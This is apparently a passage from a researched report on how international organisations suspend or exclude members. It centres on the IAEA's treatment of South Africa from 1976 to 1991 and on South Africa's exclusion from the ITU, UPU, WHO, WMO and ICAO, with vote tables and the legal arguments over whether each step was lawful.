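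The resolution was mainly a condemnation, but events in 1981 gave reason to worry that it might lead to further action. That year the Board condemned Israel and recommended stopping assistance to it, and the Conference stopped the assistance three months later. The United States also had more at stake than in 1981, because this time it had carried out some of the bombing itself.

Iran withdrew the resolution before the vote and deferred it to 2026. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said several members had asked for this. He also complained of intimidation by "one of the aggressors". The American envoy, Howard Solomon, said the resolution would have been "overwhelmingly defeated". Both accounts could be true, since governments that feared for the Agency's budget might have voted against the resolution. Without a vote, nobody can tell how much support Iran had or how much it lost because of the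 American warning.

At the next Conference, in September 2026, Iran called for a "zero-tolerance policy" on such attacks, according to Press TV's *Iran calls for ‘zero-tolerance’ policy on attacks against nuclear facilities at IAEA* (2026). Press TV's *15 nations reject attacks, threats against safeguarded nuclear facilities* (2026) reports that fifteen countries, including Iran, China and Russia, declared that nobody should attack or threaten safeguarded nuclear facilities. It is unclear whether Iran brought back its deferred resolution.

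The Conference adopted an Egyptian resolution calling for safeguards on every nuclear facility in the Middle East, according to Xinhua's *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East* (2026). That includes the facilities that the Security Council asked Israel in 1981 to open to inspection.

A two-thirds vote to suspend Israel looks unlikely for now. The Russian state agency RIA Novosti, citing Russia's mission in Vienna, reported that the 2026 Conference had failed to pass any of its five traditional resolutions. Governments that could not agree on those would find it much harder to agree to suspend a member, especially one the United States is determined to protect.

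A challenge to credentials would need fewer votes. Iran now sits on the General Committee, which examined credentials in the 1980s (Press TV, *Iran wins IAEA General Committee seat*, 2026). But a seat there is neither necessary nor sufficient for a challenge. In 1982 the committee's report listed Israel's credentials as valid, but Iraq persuaded the full Conference to amend the report and reject them.

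## Keeping a suspension pending: South Africa at the IAEA

Iraq followed a precedent when it challenged Israel's credentials in 1982. The General Conference had rejected South Africa's credentials three years earlier, and before that the Board of Governors had taken away South Africa's seat. In June 1987 the Board recommended suspending South Africa altogether. The Conference postponed the decision every year from 1987 to 1990, and in 1991 South Africa joined the NPT. South Africa probably joined mainly for reasons other than this prolonged pressure, although the sequence of events makes the pressure look successful.

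### The Board seat and the credentials, 1976 to 1979

South Africa had sat on the Board since 1957 as the African country most advanced in nuclear technology. On 28 September 1976 the General Conference asked the Board to consider removing South Africa. Delegates also condemned apartheid that year when the Conference examined credentials, but the president only noted their disapproval in his report.

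On 16 June 1977 the Board gave the seat to Egypt, whose nuclear technology was less advanced. According to *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a study of why foreign pressure on South Africa failed for so long, the Board accused the government of "flagrant violations" of the UN Charter and denied that it could represent Africa. Some governors, including the American, condemned apartheid but thought the Statute entitled South Africa to the seat. They had a good case, because the Statute assigns that seat by technological rank. The IAEA's 1986 summary of its dealings with South Africa records the decision without a vote count.

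Nigeria tried to go further that September. In the General Committee, which examined credentials, its delegate asked members to reject South Africa's even though the Secretariat had found them in order. The IAEA's *Record of the Twenty-Eighth Meeting* (1978) shows that the challenge spread to two more countries in less than an hour. The Soviet Union and Hungary supported Nigeria and asked the committee to reject the credentials of Chile and South Korea as well. Chile's delegate protested that the same authorities had signed his credentials for years. The committee took no vote and reported the different views, as in 1976.

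The Soviet delegate had also complained that the committee met too late in the session, when a delegation it turned away might already have done most of its work. At New Delhi in December 1979, the committee took up South Africa's credentials on the second day.

The committee favoured rejection by seven to six, but only if its chairman, Homi Sethna of India, could vote. According to the IAEA's *Examination of Delegates' Credentials* (1979), Sethna asked the American delegate to preside during the vote, but the American declined. Presiding would presumably have prevented him from voting. Canada's proposal to report a tie also failed. Sethna then told the full Conference that seven members supported rejection.

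Before the debate, the Agency's Director General reminded delegates that inspectors already covered South Africa's only operating reactor and would cover two power reactors due to open soon, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Eleventh Plenary Meeting* (1980). He had twice visited the country in the hope of bringing it into the NPT. Pakistan's delegate answered that letting South Africa stay so that it would honour its obligations amounted to giving in to blackmail.

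The Conference rejected the credentials by 49 votes to 24, with 9 abstentions. Finland objected that this amounted to suspension, which only Article XIX allowed. Rejecting credentials required only a simple majority, but 49 votes out of 73 was also just over the two-thirds majority needed for suspension. The same vote on suspension would still have lacked the Board recommendation that the Statute requires.

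The rejection covered only that session. South Africa nevertheless did not try to attend the Conference over the next six years, and after 1979 it stopped making voluntary contributions to the Agency's technical assistance fund.

### From lesser penalties to a recommendation

In September 1981 the Board removed South Africa from its Committee on Assurances of Supply, which dealt with trade in nuclear materials and equipment. Four years later the Conference called on all members to end nuclear cooperation with South Africa. The vote was 88 to 0, and the Los Angeles Times reported that the United States, Britain and 17 other countries abstained. The Conference also told the Agency to keep South Africans out of expert meetings that might help them exploit uranium from Namibia, which South Africa was occupying illegally.

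By 1986 South Africa had therefore lost, or given up, most of what a suspension would have taken away. It had no seat on the Board, stayed away from the Conference, and received no technical assistance or research contracts. It could still attend technical meetings open to all members, and occasionally did. Cuba's delegate argued in 1987 that suspension would merely legalise what the Agency was already doing.

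The Agency had also spent years trying to negotiate a safeguards agreement that would let it inspect a large new enrichment plant in South Africa. In August 1986 South Africa proposed that the agreement should lapse if the Agency curtailed any of its membership rights. It also wanted the right to withdraw nuclear material for military uses other than explosives. Hans Blix, who had become Director General in 1981, replied that the Board would not approve these terms.

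The first condition would have given a political fear a legal basis, because suspending South Africa would have ended the safeguards agreement. Such agreements normally survive a suspension, as the Agency's Legal Adviser explained in 1988. South Africa may not have expected the Agency to accept. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty* draws on the historian Robin Möser's finding that the officials in charge had decided to have the talks "delayed and dragged for as long as possible". In February 1987 South Africa complained of the Agency's "intransigent attitude" and agreed with Blix that there was no point in continuing on the basis of its draft.

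On 12 June 1987 the Board recommended suspension by 22 votes to 12, with 1 abstention. The United Nations' *Nuclear capability of South Africa* (1987) reproduces the text. The Board declared that South Africa's disregard for the UN's purposes and principles was itself a persistent violation of the Statute, the broad reading that Western governments rejected. It wanted the suspension to last until South Africa complied with the Conference's resolutions, which demanded inspection of all its nuclear plants, and with the UN Charter. To meet both conditions, South Africa would have had to give up apartheid as well as open its plants.

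### Four votes to wait

President P. W. Botha made his counter-offer on 21 September 1987, the day the Conference opened. He said South Africa was prepared to negotiate with the nuclear-weapon states about signing the NPT and hoped to sign soon. He added that the nature of the negotiations would depend on the outcome of the Conference, so the offer was a bid to avoid suspension.

The African group gave up its demand for immediate suspension and proposed that the Conference decide in 1988 instead. The Conference agreed by 60 votes to 28. It passed similar resolutions in each of the next three years, according to the Agency's records of the 1988 debate, its *Record of the Three Hundred and Twenty-Second Plenary Meeting* (1989) and its *Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Second Plenary Meeting* (1990).

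| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour | Votes needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference rejects credentials, 1979 | 49 | 24 | 9 | 67.1% | 49 |
| Board recommends suspension, June 1987 | 22 | 12 | 1 | 64.7% | 23 |
| Conference postpones decision, 1987 | 60 | 28 | 4 | 68.2% | 59 |
| Conference postpones decision, 1988 | 58 | 27 | 4 | 68.2% | 57 |
| Conference postpones decision, 1989 | 59 | 26 | 4 | 69.4% | 57 |
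| Conference postpones decision, 1990 | 54 | 26 | 3 | 67.5% | 54 |

None of these votes needed a two-thirds majority, but every vote in the Conference reached one. Even so, South Africa's opponents probably could not have suspended it whenever they liked, because it is much easier to vote to put off a decision until the next year than to vote for immediate suspension.

Several governments that voted for postponement had doubts about suspension. In 1987 Peru's delegate said suspension would not solve the real problem, and Venezuela's welcomed the delay because it might allow a negotiated solution. In 1988 Mexico's delegate hoped that South Africa would make a vote on suspension unnecessary. Suspension would have failed if two of the 60 governments that supported postponement in 1987, or one of those that supported it in 1990, had voted against suspension.

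The African group seems to have made the same calculation. India's delegate said in 1988 that more than a third of those voting would probably have opposed the group's original draft, and regretted that the African states had once again had to give way when South Africa had not. Proposing immediate suspension could have gained a few votes. The Philippines, for example, abstained in 1989 because the resolution put off the decision, so it might well have voted for suspension. But the records show more reluctant supporters than impatient ones.

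The coalition also changed over the four years. Uruguay abstained in 1987 but voted in favour in 1988 and 1989, and Chile and Colombia began voting in favour in 1990. By then communist rule had collapsed in Eastern Europe. East Germany voted against the 1990 resolution after supporting the earlier ones, while Czechoslovakia and Hungary abstained. Hungary's delegate complained that the text did not mention the changes taking place inside South Africa.

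The African group had tried to acknowledge those changes. The 1990 resolution kept the threat of suspension, but Sudan's delegate, who introduced it, said the group had replaced "vehemently condemns" with "deplores" and softened other phrases to encourage cooperation.

Postponing the vote kept the question on the agenda and the group's majority together. If the group had forced a vote and lost, South Africa would have learned that it had little to fear. But the threat lost force as the deadline moved each year, and some supporters were unhappy. Zambia's delegate warned in 1988 that delay gave South Africa's military ambitions international legitimacy. Nigeria's delegate insisted that the group was not acting from weakness and that time was on its side.

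### The arguments over suspension

Nigeria's main argument was that a government that denied most of its people their rights because of their colour could not invoke universality, a principle of including everyone. The American delegate, Richard Kennedy, replied that this confused two meanings of the word, because universality in international organisations concerns which states belong, not how they treat their citizens. Kennedy was right about the usual meaning, but Nigeria was also making a point about representation, since the delegation that the Conference would have seated spoke only for white South Africans.

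Nigeria also dismissed the promised negotiations. Its delegate said in 1989 that any country could join the NPT simply by signing it, that the treaty contained nothing to negotiate, and that South Africa was using "diversionary tactics" to weaken the Conference's resolve. Iraq and Cuba said much the same. Later evidence about the weapons programme showed that their suspicion was well founded.

The United States gave practical reasons as well as legal ones. It said the Agency needed contact with every large nuclear programme for safety, and that suspension might put existing inspections in doubt. It also argued that safeguards were voluntary, so governments would be less willing to accept them if the Agency used them as punishment. This last argument had some appeal even among those who voted with the African group. Argentina, which had not joined the NPT either, said in 1988, 1989 and 1990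 that it was voting in favour because South Africa kept violating the UN Charter, but that it opposed forcing safeguards on any member. Brazil, also outside the treaty, made a similar reservation in 1989.

The European Community's 12 members opposed any step towards suspension. They warned that it would weaken safeguards, might make nuclear plants less safe, and would set a precedent that could endanger other countries' membership. The 1977 credentials debate gives some support to the last warning, because two more countries came under attack almost at once.

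Costa Rica's fear of losing track of uranium was narrower, and it mattered because South Africa was one of the world's main exporters. Its delegate also worried that losing access to South Africa's nuclear programme would put neighbouring countries at risk. The 1988 legal opinion only partly addresses these concerns, because South Africa seems to have reported its uranium exports under a policy it had announced in 1984. In November of that year, it told the Agency about a planned sale of 1,500 tonnes. If suspended, South Africa could have dropped this policy without breaking a safeguards agreement, so Costa Rica's concern was more than a legal mistake.

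Losing inspections would have mattered less than Western delegates suggested. According to IAEA Director General Blix, inspectors in 1988 covered a research reactor, a power station, and a laboratory when it held fuel from either of them. These inspections were useful, but they did not cover the pilot enrichment plant, which was making the uranium for South Africa's bombs. The Agency therefore learned nothing from them about the activity that most worried South Africa's neighbours.

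The African group was also closer to the truth about South Africa's weapons. South Africa had completed its first nuclear device by the end of 1979. In 1987 the United States and the Netherlands nevertheless objected to a passage in the resolution implying that the country already had a nuclear weapons capability, and in 1989 the United States still said that nobody had proved this.

### Whether the threat moved South Africa

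The timing of events in 1987 suggests that the threat of suspension had some effect. In February South Africa was refusing to continue the safeguards talks on the Agency's terms. In July, five weeks after the Board's vote, its minister of economic affairs went to Vienna to discuss South Africa's position in the Agency and what joining the NPT would involve. In August South Africa ratified two conventions on nuclear accidents, as Blix had encouraged it to do in March. Botha's offer followed in September. An opponent of suspension had warned in the IAEA's 1986 debate that suspending South Africa would make it harder to persuade on nuclear safety, but the threat alone did not have that effect.

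South Africa gave up very little by making the offer, however. Blix wrote in October 1987 that his staff were ready to discuss a safeguards agreement, but by the following September no such talks had taken place. South Africa did meet the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, the three governments that received new members' NPT documents, on 12 August 1988, six weeks before the next vote on its suspension. In 1989 Cuba's delegate complained that South Africa went through the same charade before every session. South Africa's foreign minister issued another encouraging statement shortly before the 1990 vote.

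Meanwhile the weapons programme continued. South Africa built another warhead as late as 1989 and paid for two new facilities where its scientists could develop smaller warheads for missiles.

The government had reason to want to stay in the Agency. *South Africa: Have Prospects for Accession to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Improved?*, an assessment written before the country joined the treaty and posted by an online archive in 2023, lists IAEA membership among the things the government valued, along with nuclear trade and recognition as an advanced nuclear state. But it also predicts that the government would delay joining the treaty for as long as it could and would probably keep its ability to make weapons. Möser concludes that by 1985 leading figures in the programme would rather face more sanctions and a threat to the country's IAEA membership than let inspectors into the new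 enrichment plant, where they would have discovered how much foreign technology South Africa had bought.

*I at Least Want to Be Guilty* attributes this defiance to South African leaders' belief that signing the NPT would not bring relief, because foreign governments were also punishing them for apartheid. The leaders did believe the threats and feel the effects of sanctions. The title comes from Andre Buys, who later chaired a working group on South Africa's nuclear strategy. He recalled thinking that if he had to take the punishment, he at least wanted to be guilty.

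The Board's recommendation had this flaw. By accepting full inspections, South Africa would have met only one of the two conditions for ending a suspension. Individual governments made similar demands. Canada told South Africa that joining the NPT would neither end Canadian sanctions nor bring nuclear cooperation. Canada had good moral reasons for this position, but the position gave South Africa little incentive to sign. The African group would presumably have answered that apartheid was the main issue, and that rewarding a nuclear concession alone would have relieved the pressure to end it.

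Most accounts give other reasons for the eventual decision. F. W. de Klerk became president on 20 September 1989 and told officials soon afterwards that South Africa would become a full democracy, dismantle its nuclear weapons and join the NPT. The country's security had improved by then, as Cuban troops were leaving Angola under an agreement of December 1988 and the Soviet Union was losing its hold on Eastern Europe. White leaders who expected majority rule also did not want to hand nuclear weapons to the African National Congress, the main movement against apartheid.

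Historians differ mainly over emphasis. Van Wyk and Möser (2019) argue that a combination of domestic and regional factors triggered the decision and that events in Eastern Europe contributed. VeSPoTec's *Disarmament dividend* (2025), which summarises a later article by Möser, adds moral conviction to these causes. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty* attributes the decision chiefly to the end of apartheid, although its main subject is outside pressure.

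International isolation clearly mattered to de Klerk. At a cabinet retreat in December 1989 he said that South Africa could hold out for another ten or fifteen years, but only by enduring sanctions, sabotage and terror. Membership of the IAEA was a small part of this. One estimate put the cost of financial sanctions alone at between $15 billion and $27 billion, and suspension from the Agency would have cost South Africa almost nothing by comparison.

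The dates also weaken the case for the yearly votes. De Klerk approved the plan to dismantle the weapons in November 1989, and work began in secret in February 1990. When the Conference renewed its threat that September, South Africa was already taking the bombs apart. The Americans told the same session that talks held since December 1989 had helped to close the pilot enrichment plant. But de Klerk had ordered an end to the production of bomb material a month before those talks began.

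The threat may have had a more modest effect inside the government. On 1 September 1988, three weeks before the Conference's second vote, South Africa's foreign ministry recommended signing the NPT and argued that the weapons had brought more pressure and isolation. *Disarming Apartheid*, Möser's book about the decision, describes how few people made South Africa's nuclear policy in the 1980s. In such a small group, each new threat could have helped the diplomats make their case, though they kept losing the argument until de Klerk took over.

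On this evidence, the threat of suspension probably produced Botha's offer and some of the talks that followed, but not the decision to disarm. Western governments' predictions about the effects of suspension also look doubtful. Japan's delegate said in 1988 that it would end any chance of progress on safeguards. But if de Klerk acted mainly because of changes at home and in the region, suspension by the Conference in 1987 would probably not have stopped him from joining the NPT, which he could have done without the rights of IAEA membership.

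### South Africa's return

South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991 and concluded a safeguards agreement covering all its nuclear material on 16 September. It had waited until it had dismantled its nuclear weapons. It then declared several hundred kilograms of weapons-grade uranium without mentioning that most of it came from bombs, and the inspectors did not ask. Three of them later explained that they had recognised the uranium's likely origin, but that South Africa had no duty to declare what the material had been used for. Their priority was to check that none was missing.

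De Klerk finally told parliament on 24 March 1993 that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and destroyed them. Inspectors visited the former weapons factory the next day, and that July they watched South Africa disable the shafts it had dug for nuclear tests in the Kalahari Desert. The Agency did not conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use, because it had to measure the uranium left in every drum of waste.

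South Africa took part in the General Conference again in September 1994, five months after the election that made Nelson Mandela president. It also rejoined the Committee on Assurances of Supply, and in September 1995 it returned to the Board after an 18-year absence. The Conference had never suspended it, so nobody had to settle how a suspended member recovers its rights. South Africa had met the Agency's nuclear demands by the end of 1991, but it resumed its place only after apartheid had ended. That delay suggests that the second of the Board's two conditions was decisive for many members, and perhaps for South Africa itself.

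## Excluding a member when the charter has no suitable rule: South Africa in the UN agencies

South Africa's opponents at the IAEA could argue over an article on suspension, but in other UN agencies they often had weaker legal grounds. Neither the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) nor the Universal Postal Union (UPU) had a rule for removing a member because of its policies. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) could penalize members for unpaid dues or on a second, vaguer ground. African governments and their allies still won votes against South Africa in all four bodies.

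They could win because these agencies give each member one vote, and dozens of African countries joined after becoming independent around 1960. They also worked together. The Organization of African Unity (OAU) was the continent's main political body, and its *Resolution on the Expulsion of South Africa from the Twenty Ninth Session* (1975) records that in February 1975 its ministers reviewed what the African delegations had achieved at the UN and its agencies. The WMO suspended South Africa ten weeks later.

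### Out of the room at the telecommunication union

The ITU's members meet every few years in a Plenipotentiary Conference, which can rewrite the union's treaty, the International Telecommunication Convention. The conference held at Montreux in 1965 excluded the South African government from its proceedings. The legal yearbook of the United Nations (1965) lists this decision as Resolution 45, next to a separate resolution on South Africa's participation in regional conferences for Africa.

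In September 1973, 32 African governments meeting in Spain asked for a much wider ban. Their draft, printed in ITU's *Documents of the Plenipotentiary Conference (Malaga-Torremolinos, 1973)* (1973), excluded South Africa from that conference and from "any other conferences or meetings" of the union. The sponsors cited the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, three General Assembly resolutions and several earlier ITU decisions. They cited no article of ITU's *International Telecommunications Convention*, which would have done little to help them because it entitles every member to take part in the union's conferences.

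The most relevant General Assembly resolution, from 1968, called on the agencies to stop giving South Africa financial, economic, technical or other assistance. A seat at a conference is not obviously assistance. Even if it were, the Assembly could only make recommendations to the ITU, and a recommendation could not give it a power that its treaty did not.

The draft's case was stronger on Namibia, then usually called South West Africa. The General Assembly had ended South Africa's mandate over the territory in 1966, and the ITU's Administrative Council had declared that South Africa no longer represented it. But, as with Israel and the occupied territories, nobody else claimed to represent South Africa itself.

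The conference agreed to the ban within a week. The U.S. State Department's *Issues of Representation in International Organizations* lists a cable of 27 September in which the American delegation reported that the ITU had voted to exclude South Africa and Portugal from all meetings. The same 32 governments had proposed excluding Portugal over its colonial wars. Western governments often warned that a penalty for apartheid would spread to other countries, and the ITU extended it to Portugal the same week. The sponsors would have replied that white rule in South Africa and Portuguese rule in Mozambique were parts of the same problem.

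The union's members excluded South Africa again at Nairobi in 1982 and at Nice in 1989. The Nairobi conference refused to exclude Israel after the United States threatened to leave and withdraw its money. The convention had no rule for excluding either country, so the law cannot explain the different results. The ITU's legal adviser also gave an opinion in 1982 which, according to Buscemi, explicitly rejected penalties with no basis in an organisation's rules. That position is hard to reconcile with the exclusion of South Africa.

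South Africa could no longer speak or vote on decisions that directly affected it. In the 1970s, for example, developing countries were demanding that radio frequencies be shared among all nations, including those that could not yet use their share. South Africa used radio heavily and had an obvious interest in the outcome.

### Expelled again and again from the postal union

The UPU's congress opened in Vienna on 29 May 1964. A week later it expelled South Africa by 58 votes to 30, with 26 abstentions, according to *Universal Postal Union* (1966), a summary in the journal *International Organization*. Several delegates called the resolution illegal because the union could expel a country only for violating the union's regulations. The South African delegate stayed in the hall after the vote until African delegates demanded that he leave and the presiding officer asked him to go.

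The majority was small for such a serious step. It was one vote short of two-thirds of those voting for or against, and included fewer than half of the 122 countries represented in Vienna.

Five weeks after the vote, the same congress adopted a new constitution for the union. It had articles on joining and leaving, but none on expulsion. The governments that had just expelled a member did not use the new constitution to give themselves a clear power to do so. Some may have thought the matter settled, and others may not have wanted to create a power that a later majority could use against them.

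The expulsion did not last. The union excluded South Africa again at Lausanne in 1974 and expelled it again at Rio de Janeiro in 1979. The Organization of African Unity's *CM/Res.917 (XXXVIII)* later reaffirmed both decisions. The nine members of the European Community voted against the 1979 resolution. A congress does not need to expel a country that is already outside the union, so each new resolution suggests that the previous one had left South Africa's membership in doubt.

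The union's rules on joining made expulsion easy to undo. Under the 1964 constitution, any member of the UN could join the UPU without a vote by sending a formal declaration to the Swiss government, which then told the other members. The United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1981) records a Swiss notification under this rule that South Africa had rejoined with effect from 19 June 1981, less than two years after its expulsion at Rio.

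South Africa could use this route only because it still belonged to the UN. A country outside the UN would have needed the approval of two-thirds of the UPU's members. South Africa was still in the UN because the United States, Britain and France had vetoed its expulsion at the end of October 1974.

African governments did not accept South Africa's return. In 1982 the OAU condemned UPU members that were campaigning to readmit the country, and dismissed as a "pretext" the argument that its expulsion had been unconstitutional. It urged African delegations to fight the matter at the next congress, which met in Hamburg and excluded South Africa again in June 1984. In its list of decisions, the UPU describes the 1979 measure as an expulsion and the 1984 measure as an exclusion. West Germany condemned apartheid but entered a formal declaration about the 1984 resolution in the congress papers (Universal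 Postal Union, 1984).

### A vague clause at the health organization

South Africa's opponents had more of a legal basis for acting against it at the WHO. Under Article 7 of the WHO's constitution, the Health Assembly may suspend a member's voting privileges and services if the member fails to pay its dues "or in other exceptional circumstances". In March 1964 the Assembly suspended South Africa's voting privileges by adopting a resolution from more than 30 African and Middle Eastern states. Think Global Health (2022) reports that several Western countries objected because nobody had defined "exceptional circumstances".

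The Western objection had some force. Apartheid, like the WHO, dated from 1948, and a policy that had been in place for 16 years is hard to describe as an "exceptional circumstance". But the phrase is broad, and the Health Assembly decides what it covers. South Africa's system was also exceptional in that no other member had one like it. The majority had a much better legal case here than at the ITU or the UPU, and it asked for less, since South Africa lost its vote but kept its membership.

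South Africa's prime minister, Hendrik Verwoerd, said his government would not give in to a "vendetta", according to The Press (1964). He wanted to give friendly governments a chance to reverse the decision and restore the WHO's "technical character". They never managed it, and South Africa later stopped taking part in the WHO's work.

The Health Assembly then tried to create the rule it lacked. On 20 May 1965 it adopted an amendment that would let it suspend or exclude a member for "deliberately practicing a policy of racial discrimination" (World Health Organization, 1965). The amendment would also let the Assembly restore a state's rights and membership on a proposal from the Executive Board. It was clearer than the IAEA's Statute about both the grounds for removing a member and how that member could return.

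However, two-thirds of the WHO's members must accept an amendment to its constitution before it takes effect, and this one has never come into force. UK Parliament's *World Health Organisation amendment to Article 7* lists the governments that accepted it. Most are African, Asian, Latin American or formerly communist. The list also includes Austria, Greece and Iceland, but not Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, France or Italy.

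After the amendment failed, the WHO still had its vague clause, and the 1964 case was the example of how to use it. In 2022, when the legal scholar Lawrence Gostin discussed suspending Russia's vote, he cited South Africa as the precedent.

### Weather and aviation

The WMO's Congress, meeting in Geneva, suspended South Africa on 30 April 1975 until the country gave up racial discrimination, according to South African History Online's *30 April 1975*. The WMO did have a rule on suspension in its convention, which lets the Congress suspend a member that fails to pay or "otherwise fails in its obligations under the present Convention", until the member has met those obligations.

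The WMO's convention deals with weather stations and forecasts and contains no obligation concerning race. The broad reading that African delegates later urged at the IAEA would have solved this problem, but the WMO's suspension clause covers only obligations under the convention. South Africa nevertheless lost its vote and its part in running the organisation for 19 years.

At ICAO, the civil aviation organisation, African governments first tried to change the rules. Under the Chicago Convention, a state expelled from the UN already lost its ICAO membership. In 1965 they proposed that ICAO be able to expel a member whether or not the UN had done so. The attempt failed, and the Assembly only called on South Africa to abandon apartheid.

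In the early 1970s the ICAO Assembly worked around the lack of a suitable rule by deciding to stop sending South Africa any meeting invitations or documents that the Chicago Convention did not require. The convention gives every member the right to be represented in the Assembly and to cast one vote, so South Africa kept both rights.

This was the most careful of the measures because it took away only what the treaty did not guarantee. The ITU's majority could have done the same, but South Africa would then have kept its place at the union's conferences, which the African governments wanted to take away.

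| Agency | Rule available | What the majority did | What South Africa lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | None | Excluded it from the Plenipotentiary Conference in 1965 and from all meetings in 1973 | Voice and vote on telecommunication rules |
| UPU | None | Expelled or excluded it in 1964, 1974, 1979 and 1984 | Its place at congresses and, at times, its membership |
| WHO | "Exceptional circumstances" | Suspended its vote in 1964 | Its vote |
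| WMO | Failure in obligations under the convention | Suspended it in 1975 | Its rights as a member |
| ICAO | Removal only after action by the UN | Withheld invitations and documents in the early 1970s | Meetings and papers that the treaty did not guarantee |

### The agencies South Africa left

South Africa itself chose to leave three other agencies, including UNESCO in the mid-1950s and the Food and Agriculture Organization in 1963. It complained that UNESCO's work on race interfered in its affairs.

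The Governing Body of the International Labour Organization (ILO) met on 28–30 June 1963 and resolved to exclude South Africa from ILO meetings, according to South African History Online's *30 June 1963*. South Africa left the organization the following year. Leaving spared the government a long series of hostile votes and ended the argument about whether the ILO had the power to exclude a member.

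In 1979, the same year the UPU expelled South Africa, a proposal to expel it from the World Intellectual Property Organization, which oversees treaties on patents and copyright, narrowly failed. South Africa remained a member and kept paying its contributions.

### Whether the exclusions were lawful

An international organisation has only the powers its members give it, so supporters of an exclusion have to identify a legal source for the power to exclude. Buscemi, writing about Russia, reviews several sources that lawyers have considered.

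A charter that allows a body to suspend all of a member's rights arguably also allows it to suspend some of them. This argument supports the WHO, whose Assembly could have cut off services as well as the vote, but not the ITU or the UPU, which had no such broad power to suspend members. The legal scholar Konstantinos Magliveras rejects another argument, that the general purposes of such bodies imply an unwritten power to punish.

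Repeated exclusions might also create a legal power to exclude. Treaty lawyers consider how the parties have applied a treaty when they interpret it, and the ITU excluded South Africa four times in 24 years. Buscemi doubts that repeated practice can create this power when the charter contains no provision to interpret and the members share no clear understanding of what it allows. The votes and protests at the UPU show that the members had no such understanding in South Africa's case.

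The third argument relies on general international law, which sometimes permits a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make a wrongdoer stop. The UN's International Law Commission later drafted rules on when an organisation may use one against its own member. The measure must be consistent with the organisation's rules, and the organisation must have no other appropriate means of making the member comply. The ITU's ban would fail the first condition, because the convention promised every member a place at conferences. Expulsion is also harder to justify than suspension, because a countermeasure should allow normal relations to resume, and suspension does this more easily.

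Some scholars would relax these conditions. Buscemi describes the view that an organisation may rely on general international law once it has tried every penalty in its own treaty and failed to end the wrong. On this view, an organisation whose treaty contains no penalties could do so immediately. Buscemi finds the practice inconclusive, partly because organisations that impose such penalties rarely call them countermeasures.

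Supporters of the ITU's ban might also have argued that the Plenipotentiary Conference, as the union's supreme organ, could decide what the union's treaty meant. In practice it did, because no court stopped it, and the International Court of Justice has never ruled on any of these exclusions. But even a supreme organ usually needs governments to ratify a change to the treaty, as the WHO's amendment illustrates. Amendments would be unnecessary if a conference could acquire new powers simply by using them.

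The exclusions from the ITU and the UPU therefore seem to have had no legal basis, while the WHO's suspension of South Africa seems legally defensible. The WMO based its suspension on a clause that fits apartheid poorly.

Western governments had a weaker answer to the question of what Africans should have done instead. The European Community's members held that expulsion was a political matter for the Security Council and the General Assembly under the UN Charter. African governments had already tried to have South Africa expelled that way. In October 1974 the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, asked five members of the Security Council to help keep South Africa in the UN, and within two weeks three Western vetoes blocked the expulsion. The U.S. State Department records that on 12 November the General Assembly suspended South Africa's participation for the rest of its session.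 The vetoes help to explain why the campaign turned to the technical agencies, but they did not give those agencies any new powers.

Legal scholars have also doubted that expulsion is wise. Louis Sohn, who published a study of forced withdrawal in 1964, thought it a weapon for politicians rather than statesmen. Henry Schermers and Niels Blokker call it "a token of impotence". Jerzy Makarczyk, writing in 1982, preferred suspension as more constructive. The UPU's experience supports his view in one respect, because expulsion let South Africa return by filing a declaration, which a suspended member could not have done.

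The practice returned in 2022, when the European Conference of Postal and Telecommunications Administrations suspended Russia and Belarus by 34 votes to none. Its rules, too, allowed suspension only for unpaid contributions.

### What carried on regardless

South Africa remained a member of the ITU throughout, according to *International Telecommunication* by its foreign ministry, DIRCO. It also joined the 1965 convention, which the Montreux conference had drawn up while excluding South Africa. In April 1967 the Soviet republic of Byelorussia complained in a letter to the UN that the ITU's secretariat had told members of South Africa's accession, for itself and for South West Africa. Byelorussia called this illegal and objected above all to the claim to act for South West Africa (United Nations, *Question of South West Africa*, 1967). The secretariat seems to have treated the accession as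 routine paperwork.

The registration of radio frequencies probably continued for the same reason. A government registers a frequency by sending a notice to the ITU. The 1973 ban covered conferences and meetings, but the International Frequency Registration Board, which handled these notices, was a permanent organ of the union. The 1989 resolution, as South Africa's foreign ministry describes it, also excluded the country from the union's "activities", which could have included registration. But refusing South Africa's notices would have hurt its neighbours too, because their broadcasters would have had no official record of which South African transmitters to avoid.

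The UPU's constitution allowed mail to continue even after a member was expelled. A postal service that exchanged mail with a territory outside the union had to act as an intermediary for the other members, and the union's ordinary rules applied to that mail. So long as one member still exchanged mail with South Africa, the rest could send letters through it. Many of the governments that opposed the expulsions had no reason to stop exchanging mail directly. While it was expelled, however, South Africa had no say in the union's rules for its mail.

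South Africa probably continued to exchange weather observations with other countries after its suspension, although there is less direct evidence for this. It had good reason to keep sending observations, because its forecasters needed other countries' readings in return and ships rounding the Cape depended on both.

A wider study, the CIA's *Politicization of International Technical Organizations* (1975), also supports this. It examined ten bodies, including the ITU, UPU, WHO, WMO and ICAO, through interviews with the American officials who dealt with them and searches of press archives. It counted attempts to expel a member as political rhetoric, which it distinguished from damage to the technical work. Many officials first called politicization a serious problem, but when pressed they often could not name a programme or budget that had changed. The study found more than slight damage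 only in the ILO, where officials blamed conflict between democratic and socialist ideologies.

The reasons it gives are persuasive. Developing countries wanted the benefits the agencies provided, and many sent a diplomat who had little to say about the technical items on the agenda. Agency staff could also arrange the timetable. One conference kept its last two days for disputes such as the Arab-Israeli conflict, so delegates finished their technical business first.

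But the study examined whether the agencies were still useful to the United States, so it could easily have missed harm to South Africa or its neighbours. It also appeared in August 1975, too soon after the WMO's decision to detect a slow decline in cooperation.

The survival of these links weakens both sides' claims. Western governments had warned that politics would wreck the technical agencies, but letters and radio signals seem to have kept getting through. For the same reason, the exclusions put little practical pressure on South Africa. It mostly lost its status and its say in making the rules, and its opponents had the power to take little else.

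### Readmission

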